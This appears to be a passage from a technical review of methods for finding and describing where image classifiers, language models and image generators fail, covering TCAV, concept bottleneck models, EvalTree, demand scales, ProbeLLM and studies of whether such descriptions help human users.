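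Confounding can also affect a concept's direction. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles", although colour has nothing to do with that class. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles, so it probably didn't need red. The direction for "red" had partly become a direction for "triangle". Repeating the test with other random pictures doesn't solve this, because the two concepts remain linked. Similarly, if every example picture has stripes on the left, the direction for "stripes" may represent "stripes on the left".

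The choice of comparison pictures also affects how accurate the simple classifier in step 3 is. When Nicolson and colleagues tried to define medical features of skin lesions using random pictures for comparison, the classifier was only 50–65% accurate. When they compared lesions that had a feature with lesions that lacked it, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Accuracy was 80–90% for irrelevant features such as a ruler in the picture. TCAV may therefore be better at testing for obvious shortcuts than for the subtle signs doctors look for.

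A person using TCAV has to think of the concept to test. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, which finds concepts automatically. ACE cuts 50 pictures of a class into pieces of three sizes, clusters pieces that the network represents similarly, removes rare or unusual pieces, and gives each remaining cluster a TCAV score.

People recognised the clusters easily. Thirty participants found the odd one out among six pictures 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. Naming the clusters was harder, and on average only 56% of participants chose the most common word or a synonym. ACE can also split what looks like one concept into several clusters, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. Because it works with pieces of pictures, it is poorly suited to finding a property of the whole picture, such as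 darkness.

For pictures labelled "basketball", ACE ranked the players' shirts as more important than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 of the training pictures and found shirts in 48. They also checked ACE's rankings for 100 classes by removing concepts from pictures. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right.

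A TCAV score alone can support the claim that the network's score for zebra tends to rise with stripes, if the result holds in several layers and with different comparison pictures. Warning that the network misses basketball games played without team shirts would require counting its errors on pictures of such games.

### Changing the feature

The most direct test is to change the feature and keep everything else the same. A developer could take 100 daylight photographs that the classifier gets right and darken each one. If the classifier then gets 35 wrong, the darkening caused those errors. If adding snow to the same photographs causes only one error, snow matters much less. If the edits look like real darkness and snow, the developer can tell a driver that poor light makes the classifier miss signs.

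Many features are hard to edit realistically in a picture. Konforti and colleagues avoid editing pictures by using a *concept bottleneck model*, a network with two parts. The *concept encoder* estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list is present, such as "medium size" or "black bill". The *label predictor* chooses the label from these concepts alone. A researcher can overwrite one concept and see how the label changes.

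Their method, CB-SLICE, looks for groups among the held-out examples that such a model gets wrong. It first scores how strongly each concept affects the prediction:

score = (1 − c) × D(prediction if absent, original prediction) + c × D(prediction if present, original prediction)

Here c is the probability that the encoder gives the concept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the new probabilities are q₁, q₂ and so on, and the original ones are p₁, p₂ and so on, then D = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

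Suppose the encoder gives "medium size" a probability of 0.8, which the model rounds to "present". The label predictor then gives "waterbird" 70% and "landbird" 30%. Changing the concept to "absent" changes these probabilities to 20% and 80%. Then D = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.53. Setting the concept to "present" changes nothing, so the score is 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.11.

If the encoder had given "medium size" a probability of 99%, the score would be only 0.01 × 0.53 = 0.005, even if the bird were small and this mistake had caused the wrong label. The score measures a concept's expected influence without using the correct answer for that concept, so it can give a low rank to a concept that the encoder gets wrong with high confidence.

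CB-SLICE then continues as follows:

1. It averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.
2. It describes each error by the encoder's confidence in these concepts, converting each probability c to ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), and clusters the errors with a mixture model. Additional terms favour groups whose members share both the correct and the predicted concepts.
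3. For each group, it finds the concepts whose change would most alter an example's probability of belonging to the group. These concepts become the group's keywords.
4. It ranks the groups, favouring those that are compact, not too small, and wrong in the same way.

The keywords in step 3 show what distinguishes a group from the others. They come from concepts that can influence the label, but CB-SLICE doesn't choose them by checking whether correcting those concepts would fix the group's errors.

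Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weak groups:

- In Waterbirds, the weak groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.
- In CelebA, a set of portraits that the model sorts by sex, they are men with blonde hair and women with heavy makeup.
- In MetaShift, they are cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
- In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits. The weak groups are pairs of 1s that are not red, because 90% of such pairs are, and pairs of 2s, which are rare.

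The next table gives results for models whose two parts the researchers trained one after the other. In each cell, the first number is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the whole matching group that belongs to the known weak group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
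| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| Ordinary clustering (k-means) | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

CB-SLICE did best on almost every measure, but the comparison favours it because it clusters only errors, where weak groups are much more common. The published accuracies for Waterbirds imply about 115 errors in 3,696 pictures. Landbirds on water make up about 24% of these errors but only 4% of all pictures, so even a random set of errors would score far better than a random set of pictures.

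CB-SLICE also formed more groups than most of its competitors. On CelebA it formed 16, while Domino formed two. The benchmark matches each known weak group to the best of a method's groups, so a method with more groups has more chances of a good match. The table is good evidence that CB-SLICE finds the known weak groups, but its advantage may come partly from forming more groups rather than from using concepts.

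### Errors that don't start with a concept

Konforti and colleagues argue that because the label depends on the predicted concepts, systematic errors "must originate from these concept predictions". This is true of some of the errors they report. In one group from MNIST-Sum, the encoder misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so the model gave a total of 5 instead of 6. A user could be told "it sometimes reads a 3 as a 2, which makes the total too low".

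Other errors in the same experiment contradict the premise. For one group of paired 2s, the encoder read both digits correctly, but the label predictor gave a total of 5 instead of 4. The training data contained very few such pairs. Konforti and colleagues recognise this kind of failure and recommend collecting more examples of the rare combination. The behaviour description would also differ, because the error is in adding the digits, not reading them.

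A developer can separate the two kinds of failure by giving the label predictor the correct value of every concept. This removes the errors caused by wrong concept predictions, so any that remain came from the label predictor or from an incomplete list of concepts.

An incomplete concept list can make errors unavoidable. Suppose 100 photographs have the same values for every listed concept, but 90 show stop signs and ten show another sign. The label predictor has to give all 100 the same label, so it can get at most 90 right. CB-SLICE can't name the missing feature that would separate them, and may instead name a listed concept that often occurs with it. The lists in these experiments included backgrounds, hair colour and whether the digits were red, so they already contained concepts that described most of the known weak groups. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE may work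 less well when lists are incomplete or labels are wrong. In MetaShift, the concept labels came from CLIP, so errors in CLIP could affect the explanations.

Information can also *leak* past the concepts. A label predictor that receives exact probabilities might learn that 0.91 for "black bill" usually means water in the background, while 0.99 usually means land. The prediction would then depend on the background, even though the concept is called "black bill". Konforti and colleagues reduce leakage by passing only "present" or "absent" to the label predictor.

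Rounding doesn't ensure that the encoder predicts a concept from the right evidence. In one group of landbirds that the model labelled as waterbirds, CB-SLICE attributed the error to a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so this mistake plausibly led to the wrong label. The encoder may, however, have predicted size partly from the water behind the birds. Changing the concept shows how size affects the label, but a developer would have to change the background to test whether the water caused the size error.

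An explanation of a concept bottleneck model may not apply to an ordinary network trained for the same task. The ordinary network got 75% of waterbirds on land and 76% of dogs indoors right, compared with 48% of each for the bottleneck model in the table. If a product uses the ordinary network, CB-SLICE's explanation of the bottleneck model is only a suggestion of what to test in it.

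## Breaking down language models and image generators by skill and difficulty

A road-sign classifier does one task and chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a developer can sort its errors by the correct label. A language model can solve equations, write programs and summarise letters, and no single list of labels covers its answers. Developers therefore group tasks by the skill they require, by a property such as how long they take, or by how much they demand of the model. They can also have another model write new test questions instead of using a fixed dataset. This makes it easy to add examples to a small group, but the new questions can be faulty and their answers wrong.

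### Success by task length and type of work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) contains a breakdown that people outside the field can understand. The company estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. (An agent is a language model that can carry out many steps on its own, such as editing files and running programs.) The table gives the success rates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), grouped by how long each task would take a person.

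| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also found that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

"It finishes about half of the jobs that would take a person an afternoon" is a useful behaviour description, and readers can understand it without knowing how an agent works. But the time bands are estimates of human effort. Staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise may not measure improvement on the same kind of work. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter than coding tasks. To separate the effect of task type from the effect of task length, a reader would need the success rate for each type of work within one time band, just as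 a developer has to compare snow photographs taken in the same light.

Public summaries of such figures can easily leave out their definitions. The summary of Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* says that agents complete 46% of "multi-hour research jobs" and fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The 46% applies only to tasks of two to four hours, and the 75% includes every task that an agent didn't finish alone, even if it needed only a little help from a person.

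### A tree of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, group the questions in a benchmark by skill automatically:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill it requires.
2. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into two to ten groups with similar embeddings, then divides each group again, until it reaches single questions or can find no clear split.
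4. Starting from the smallest groups, GPT-4o mini writes a phrase that summarises the skills in each group.

The embedding comes from the skill, not the question, so a problem about trains and a problem about taps can be grouped together if both require the same calculation.

On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the problems that required counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required analysing geometric relationships using trigonometry.

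The developer chooses an accuracy threshold, and EvalTree counts a branch as weak if the model's accuracy on it is significantly below that threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a branch of 20 questions is weak if the model gets at most 7 right, and a branch of 100 is weak if it gets at most 51 right. EvalTree reports a weak branch only if all its larger sub-branches are also weak. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic operations, EvalTree checks the sub-branches of algebra and may report only abstract algebra.

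Unlike JANUS, EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests, so some of the branches it reports may look weak only by chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold. They also provide better evidence that the weaknesses are real. When they assigned held-out questions to the tree's branches, accuracy in the weak branches was generally below the threshold. The same was true when they used MATH to find the weak branches and a different collection, CollegeMath, to test accuracy in them.

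A language model writes every skill name in the tree. In some experiments, a language model also decided which held-out questions matched a name. A teacher might sort the same questions differently.

A model's poor score on a branch can also reveal a fault in the scoring. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. On a branch that EvalTree described as inclusive and ethical communication, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B. Many of the requests in this branch were toxic, and Zeng and colleagues observed that voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the ranking that GPT-4 is bad at ethical communication.

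### Rating questions by what they demand

EvalTree draws each tree's skill names from one benchmark, so a developer can't easily compare branches from different trees. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead chose the skills in advance, mostly from earlier research on human and animal abilities. They rated every question on the same 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

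Each scale has written instructions with three sample questions per level. The well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve, which in its simplest form is:

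success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, a is the model's ability and k is the steepness of the curve. When d equals a, the success rate is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. With an illustrative k of 1, it would answer 79% of questions correctly at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

Unlike average accuracy, ability should not depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama's average accuracy on the science questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would reduce this average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Abilities above 5 are less certain because the set has no separate levels beyond 5, and the researchers add an artificial point to the curve, with half the total weight, that assumes no success at level 20.

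The scales can explain results that seem to contradict each other. The *Nature* version of *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. One medium-sized DeepSeek model, whose reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. A typical GSM8K question requires reasoning at levels 0 to 2, while OlymMATH Hard requires about 4 or 5. The model also scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%), although GPQA requires less reasoning. The scales suggest that the model had difficulty with the scientific knowledge GPQA requires.

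Five people rated a sample of questions to check whether the scales made sense to others. The researchers measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually consider 0.7 good. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with the rating they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86. However, such an index can be high because nearly every question gets the same rating. This is a concern for the scale that covers understanding other minds, because most of the benchmarks hardly test that skill.

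A stronger test is whether the ratings predict which new questions a model will answer correctly. For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a simple program to make this prediction from the ratings. They compared it with a program that used embeddings of the question's words and with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

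| Predictor | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 |

On new benchmarks, the AUC for the ratings fell to 0.75, but the other two predictors did worse. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the ratings' AUC advantage over the trained language model marginal. The ratings did much better on calibration, which measures whether things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. On new tasks, the predicted chances were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the ratings and 7.5 with the trained language model. Calibration matters more than AUC to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

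Good predictions don't prove that a model fails because it lacks the named ability. Zhou and colleagues predicted about as well with only six of the scales, and some scales tend to rise and fall together. A low score for logical reasoning might therefore partly reflect another difficulty in the same questions.

### Generating questions where a model fails

A fixed benchmark may contain only a few questions on a weak skill, or none. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, have a language model write new questions, using web search and a programming tool to work out the correct answers. The system starts with benchmark questions and extends them in two ways. It either writes a question on a topic it hasn't covered or varies an existing question, for example by changing a name. To decide which question to build on next, it gives each candidate a score:

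score = share of its new questions that the model failed + β × √(ln(N) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the system has already built on this question, N is the same count for the question it came from, and β sets how much the search favours less explored questions. Suppose β is 0.5 and N is 20. Question A has led to ten new questions, six of which the model failed, so it scores 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87. Question B has led to two, one of which the model failed, so it scores 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11. The system builds on B because it has explored B less.

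The next step is to group the failures. A language model describes what went wrong in each answer, and an embedding combines this description with the question. Clustering then groups failures that have similar questions and similar errors. A language model names each cluster based on three typical failures and some less typical ones, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help prevent descriptions that are too broad, such as "fails at chemistry" for a model that fails at only one kind of chemistry problem.

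Human reviewers found that about 94% of the generated questions had correct reference answers, and they agreed with every automatic grade they checked. The wrong reference answers can still inflate failure rates. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, failed 29% of its questions on average. If 6% of all its questions had wrong reference answers and it answered those questions correctly, about a fifth of its recorded failures would actually be correct answers.

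Many failures also don't form a pattern. Clustering left out 50.5% of the cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Error rates depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did, and the number of failure clusters rose from 6 to 11. Gemini had the lowest error rate of the four models tested on Claude's questions, but on Llama's it was level with DeepSeek V3.2 and well behind GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues conclude that the relative trends stay consistent, but the ranking of models changed with the question writer in these results. This may be because the two writers chose different topics or because one of them wrote more faulty questions.

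None of these error rates measures how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the search looks for questions the model will get wrong. Huang and colleagues also tried two earlier search methods on Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the same benchmark of academic questions. The same model had error rates of 46% and 67% with the earlier methods and 86% with ProbeLLM, so the differences come from the search. Before using one of ProbeLLM's clusters to describe a model's behaviour, a developer would have to measure the model's accuracy on ordinary questions that fit the cluster.

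### Mapping an image generator's failures

Image generators allow an even more systematic search, because a developer can combine objects and properties at will. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Atlas*, listed 758 objects and 437 properties, such as colours and materials. A language model proposed many of them and marked which combinations make sense. With up to two properties per object, there are about 7.4 million combinations.

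The search starts with single objects and adds one property at a time. For each combination, the image generator makes 25 pictures. For each picture, a second model chooses the best description of the object and of each property from several similar options. If fewer than 80% of its choices match the request, the combination counts as a failure and the search doesn't extend it. For example, if the generator can't draw a dog, the search never tries "jumping dog". This saves time and keeps the descriptions short, but it can miss combinations that are easier to draw than the simpler ones they extend. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that "a red strawberry" may be easier than "a strawberry".

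| Combination | Stable Diffusion 1.5: failures ÷ tested | SDXL Turbo: failures ÷ tested |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 ÷ 758 | 91 ÷ 758 |
| With one property | 113,418 ÷ 134,816 | 108,111 ÷ 150,170 |
| With two properties | 133,850 ÷ 303,893 | 331,740 ÷ 889,487 |
| Total | 247,430 ÷ 439,467 | 439,942 ÷ 1,040,415 |

SDXL Turbo has far more failures in total, although it failed on a smaller share of the combinations at every level. It succeeded more often early on, so the search had more combinations left to extend. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to compare the totals. Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 84% of requests with one property and 44% of requests with two. This does not mean that requests with two properties are easier, because the search had already excluded combinations that contained a known failure.

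"Failure" is also defined broadly, since the generator can draw a combination correctly in more than three-quarters of its attempts and still fail. Some results are due to chance. A generator that draws an object correctly 85% of the time has about a 16% chance of failing the test by getting fewer than 20 of 25 pictures right. Other results are wrong because the model that judges the pictures makes mistakes.

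Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to scarce training data if the combination appears in the training set much less often than the average combination of the same size. They treat this as a clue to which pictures to collect, not as proof that more data would solve the problem. To support the claim that scarcity caused the failure, a developer would also need to know how many successful combinations are just as rare.

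### Using weak groups to choose training data

Training a model on a weak skill is a practical test of whether the group of examples that revealed it is useful. In one of EvalTree's experiments, a language model wrote new training problems aimed at the branches where Llama 3.1 8B was weak. Training Llama on these problems raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training it on the same number of problems aimed at mathematics in general.

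In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) use finer groups called *capability slices*. They label each test question by the information available to the model, the type of task, the steps needed to solve it, and the required form of the answer. Questions with the same labels form a slice, even if they come from different benchmarks.

In their first case, further training improved a model on nearly every benchmark but cut its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from about 47 to 25. The labels for the form of the answer suggested that the cause was not worse reasoning, because the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The researchers found that a mistake in the training program had stopped the model from learning when to end a text. After they corrected it, the score rose to 66 with the same training data.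 A developer who relied on the benchmark's name might have added reasoning problems to the training data instead of looking for a mistake in the program.

In the second case, the data did need to change. The model could solve almost no problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Li and colleagues broke the problems down by the steps needed and found that the model was especially weak at certain combinations, involving skills such as counting and keeping track of constraints. They then chose training examples that required the weakest combinations more often. With 128 attempts at each problem, the number the model solved at least once rose from two to eight of the 30 problems for 2025, and from none to eight of the 30 for 2026. Performance on general benchmarks hardly changed. Since the researchers found the weakness by analysing the evaluation problems, new problems that require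 the same steps would be a stronger test.

### How soon a breakdown goes out of date

The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, so any description of how such a system behaves needs to include a date and the model's name.

Huang and colleagues compared successive models from OpenAI and Mistral. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, failed 75% of the generated questions, and its failures formed 16 clusters. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, failed 29%, and its failures formed five clusters. One of the five covered a narrow topic in spectroscopy that a description for the general public could leave out. Among Mistral's small models, the error rate fell from 81% in 2023 to 57% in 2025, but the failures formed 16 clusters in both years.

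Huang and colleagues interpret fewer clusters as a sign that newer models have overcome whole categories of weakness. Part of the decline may occur because newer models have fewer failures to cluster. On 400 questions, a model that fails 75% has 300 failures to cluster, while one that fails 29% has 116. With fewer failures, small groups are more likely to go unnoticed.

The named groups can still be used after the results for particular models are out of date. EvalTree builds its tree from the questions, so a developer can measure a new model on the same branches without building another tree. The demand levels in Zhou and colleagues' scales don't depend on any model either, and the scales have no upper limit. But as models improve, developers need harder questions to find the limits of their abilities. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models in Zhou and colleagues' study, already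 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and the best models still had some success at level 5.

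## Experiments on whether group descriptions help people

A description of a group is useful only if it is true and its reader can act on it. Researchers have tested both with people. In some experiments, participants look at a group of examples and say where the model fails. In others, they use an AI system to do a task, with or without information about the cases it tends to get wrong.

### Working out what is wrong from a slice

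Johnson and colleagues gave slices from an image model to 15 computer science students, all of whom had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked with it. The model recognised objects in everyday photographs, and its weaknesses had arisen naturally. The researchers chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random batches of errors, which made 60 slices.

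Participants saw 20 pictures from each slice, with the errors marked in red, and wrote down what kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. They did not know which method had produced each slice. Each person described 12 slices, and three people described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions.

To check a description, the researchers searched for pictures that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found enough pictures for 136 of the descriptions.

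| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The share of correct descriptions differed significantly only between Domino and random errors. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot narrowly missed the 5% level (p = 0.059), and PlaneSpot did better than Domino in Plumb and colleagues' benchmark, where the researchers had planted the weaknesses. The statistical test also treated the descriptions as independent, although three people described each slice and each person wrote 12 descriptions, so the p-values overstate how certain the results are.

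The percentages depend on how the researchers searched for matching pictures. Their search program tended to rank clear views of an object highest. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the top-ranked pictures for "broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli pictures. For the main results, the researchers therefore compared one set of search results with another. When they compared search results with all pictures of the object instead, the share of correct descriptions fell from 51% to 37%. When they also changed the search method, it rose to 68%. The ranking is more trustworthy than any one percentage, because Domino came first and random errors last each time.

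The searches also covered the same collection of pictures that the slices came from, so some of the pictures that suggested a description may also have helped to confirm it. Held-out data would have prevented this.

### Why a tidy slice can mislead

Coherence barely correlated with correctness (0.06 to 0.08). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. An algorithm that looks for errors can return only the pictures in a group that the model got wrong, as in the earlier example of twenty snow photographs.

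With a random sample of errors, a developer can check for this problem using a simple formula:

error rate in the group = overall error rate × (group's share of the errors ÷ group's share of all pictures)

Suppose a model misses 20% of all giraffes. If zebras appear in 30% of the missed giraffe pictures but only 10% of all giraffe pictures, the model misses 20% × 3 = 60% of giraffes with zebras. If zebras appear in 10% of both, it misses the usual 20%. This calculation doesn't work for a slice from Domino or PlaneSpot, because these methods choose pictures partly for their similarity. Zebras could appear in every picture in the slice and still be rare among all the model's errors.

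Participants also disagreed about what they saw. All three people gave the same description for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. A description therefore depends partly on which developer writes it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could treat the differing descriptions as possibilities to test. One participant asked to retrieve more pictures while writing, to see how good the description was. That feature could help developers catch false descriptions early.

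### Showing descriptions to people who use a system

Cabrera and colleagues tested behaviour descriptions on 225 online workers in the United States. Each worker labelled 30 items in one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. A third of the workers had no AI, and a third saw an AI's answer for every item. The rest also saw an AI's answer for every item and, for ten items, a sentence about the AI's accuracy on items of that type. This sentence appeared beside the item, so workers didn't have to remember it or decide whether it applied.

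The researchers set the AI's answers themselves instead of using a real model. They made 19 of 20 answers right for ordinary items, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. They chose the weak groups by hand, using earlier research on common failures, published tables of errors, and similarities between birds.

| Task | Weak groups | Gain with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI (95% interval) |
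|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | Not significant |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points |

These gains combine the effect of the AI with the effect of the descriptions. Comparing with workers who saw only the AI's answers isolates the effect of the descriptions, and the overall difference from that group was not significant in any task. But with about 25 workers per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

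Much of the gain came from ordinary items, where workers benefited from accepting the AI's answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people who know where an AI fails see it as more reliable elsewhere. This is plausible, but workers who saw the answers without descriptions also improved on ordinary items, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

The descriptions helped most clearly on the woodpecker task. Workers who saw only the AI's answers did worse than workers who had no AI, because they trusted wrong answers. Workers who also saw the descriptions avoided this drop. The descriptions had little room to help on the satellite task, because people got about 90% right on their own and could spot the AI's mistakes without being warned.

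Workers with and without descriptions gave similar ratings for how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again. A company that judged its descriptions by customer satisfaction could therefore miss an effect on decisions.

The hotel-review experiment shows that people may not know how to use a true description. The task has only two possible answers, so when the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A worker who reversed the AI's answers in both weak groups and accepted all the others would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading the reviews. Accepting every answer would have given 22, or 73%, and workers averaged less than that even with the descriptions. A direct instruction, such as "choose the other answer", might have worked better than a percentage, but the experiment did not test one.

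### The stated accuracy and the size of the gain

The researchers told workers that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. With the same accuracy on each kind of item, the AI would be 90% accurate overall if the weak groups made up about 8% of the items. The researchers made them a third of the items to keep the session from running too long.

Both groups with an AI received the same false figure, so the comparison between them is not obviously unfair. However, the descriptions partly corrected that figure by showing that the AI was often wrong, so some of their benefit might disappear if users received an accurate overall figure from the start.

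The large share of weak items also makes descriptions look more useful than they would be in practice. For a user who would otherwise accept every answer, the most that a description of one group can add to overall accuracy is roughly:

gain = group's share of the cases × (accuracy of what the user does instead − AI's accuracy)

Both accuracies are for cases in the group, so the overall gain also depends on the group's share of all cases. In the weak groups of hotel reviews, reversing the AI's answers would raise accuracy from 30% to 70%. That would raise overall accuracy by about 13 points if those groups contained a third of the reviews, but by only about 3 points if they contained 8%. Even the smaller gain may be worthwhile if the errors are serious.

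The formula also gives the loss in accuracy from a false description. Suppose a description warns users about 8% of cases, but the AI is 95% accurate on them and the users are 70% accurate on their own. If the users follow the warning, overall accuracy falls by two points. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions were true by design, but about half of the descriptions that Johnson and colleagues checked were false, so an experiment with untested descriptions could have a worse result.

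### Which patterns people can learn

Some patterns of failure are easier to learn than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which objects move along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin classifies each as defective or not. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They can also press a button to get the correct answer, which earns nothing. Nothing about an object shows whether it is defective, so players can do well only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

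In one game, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One player first learned to reject Marvin's answers for small red circles, and later for small blue ones. The player made most of their wrong choices in the first 45 rounds, before recognising that colour didn't matter. Telling the player that Marvin was wrong about small circles might have prevented many of these mistakes, but the researchers did not test this.

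Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as "red squares", than when they followed two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. There were 25 online workers per condition, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed people who tried but couldn't learn the pattern, so the results may overstate how well the general public would do.

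The researchers also made the pattern less reliable. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects in the pattern but always right about the others, players still improved over time. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the others, players chose correctly about half the time and hardly improved.

The payments may explain part of this last result. If Marvin is wrong with probability e, accepting an answer earns on average:

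4 × (1 − e) − 16 × e cents

This equals 4 cents when Marvin is always right, 1 cent when e is 15%, and zero when e is 20%. Players in the hardest condition therefore had little reason to accept Marvin's answers even outside the pattern.

Most real systems make errors both inside and outside a named group. The road-sign classifier in the worked example misclassifies 40% of snow photographs and 8.4% of the rest. A user who hears only that it "fails in snow" might expect it to be always wrong in snow and always right elsewhere, so a behaviour description should give both error rates.

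### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

Another approach is to teach people the pattern before they start work. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with 150 online workers who answered questions about short passages. They considered using a real question-answering model but found only a few small groups of questions on which it did badly, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some topics, such as music, and always wrong on others.

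A third of the workers had nine lessons. In each, they answered a question and then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting questions and a list of words typical of the topic. They then wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI. In the test, they either answered each of 15 questions themselves or let the AI answer. They could see their rules but not the AI's answers.

Of the 50 workers, 25 wrote correct rules. 14 misjudged the pattern, for example by writing that the AI was good at "people" when the right topic was musicians, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Among 50 workers whose lessons used LIME to choose examples and highlight words, only 14 wrote correct rules.

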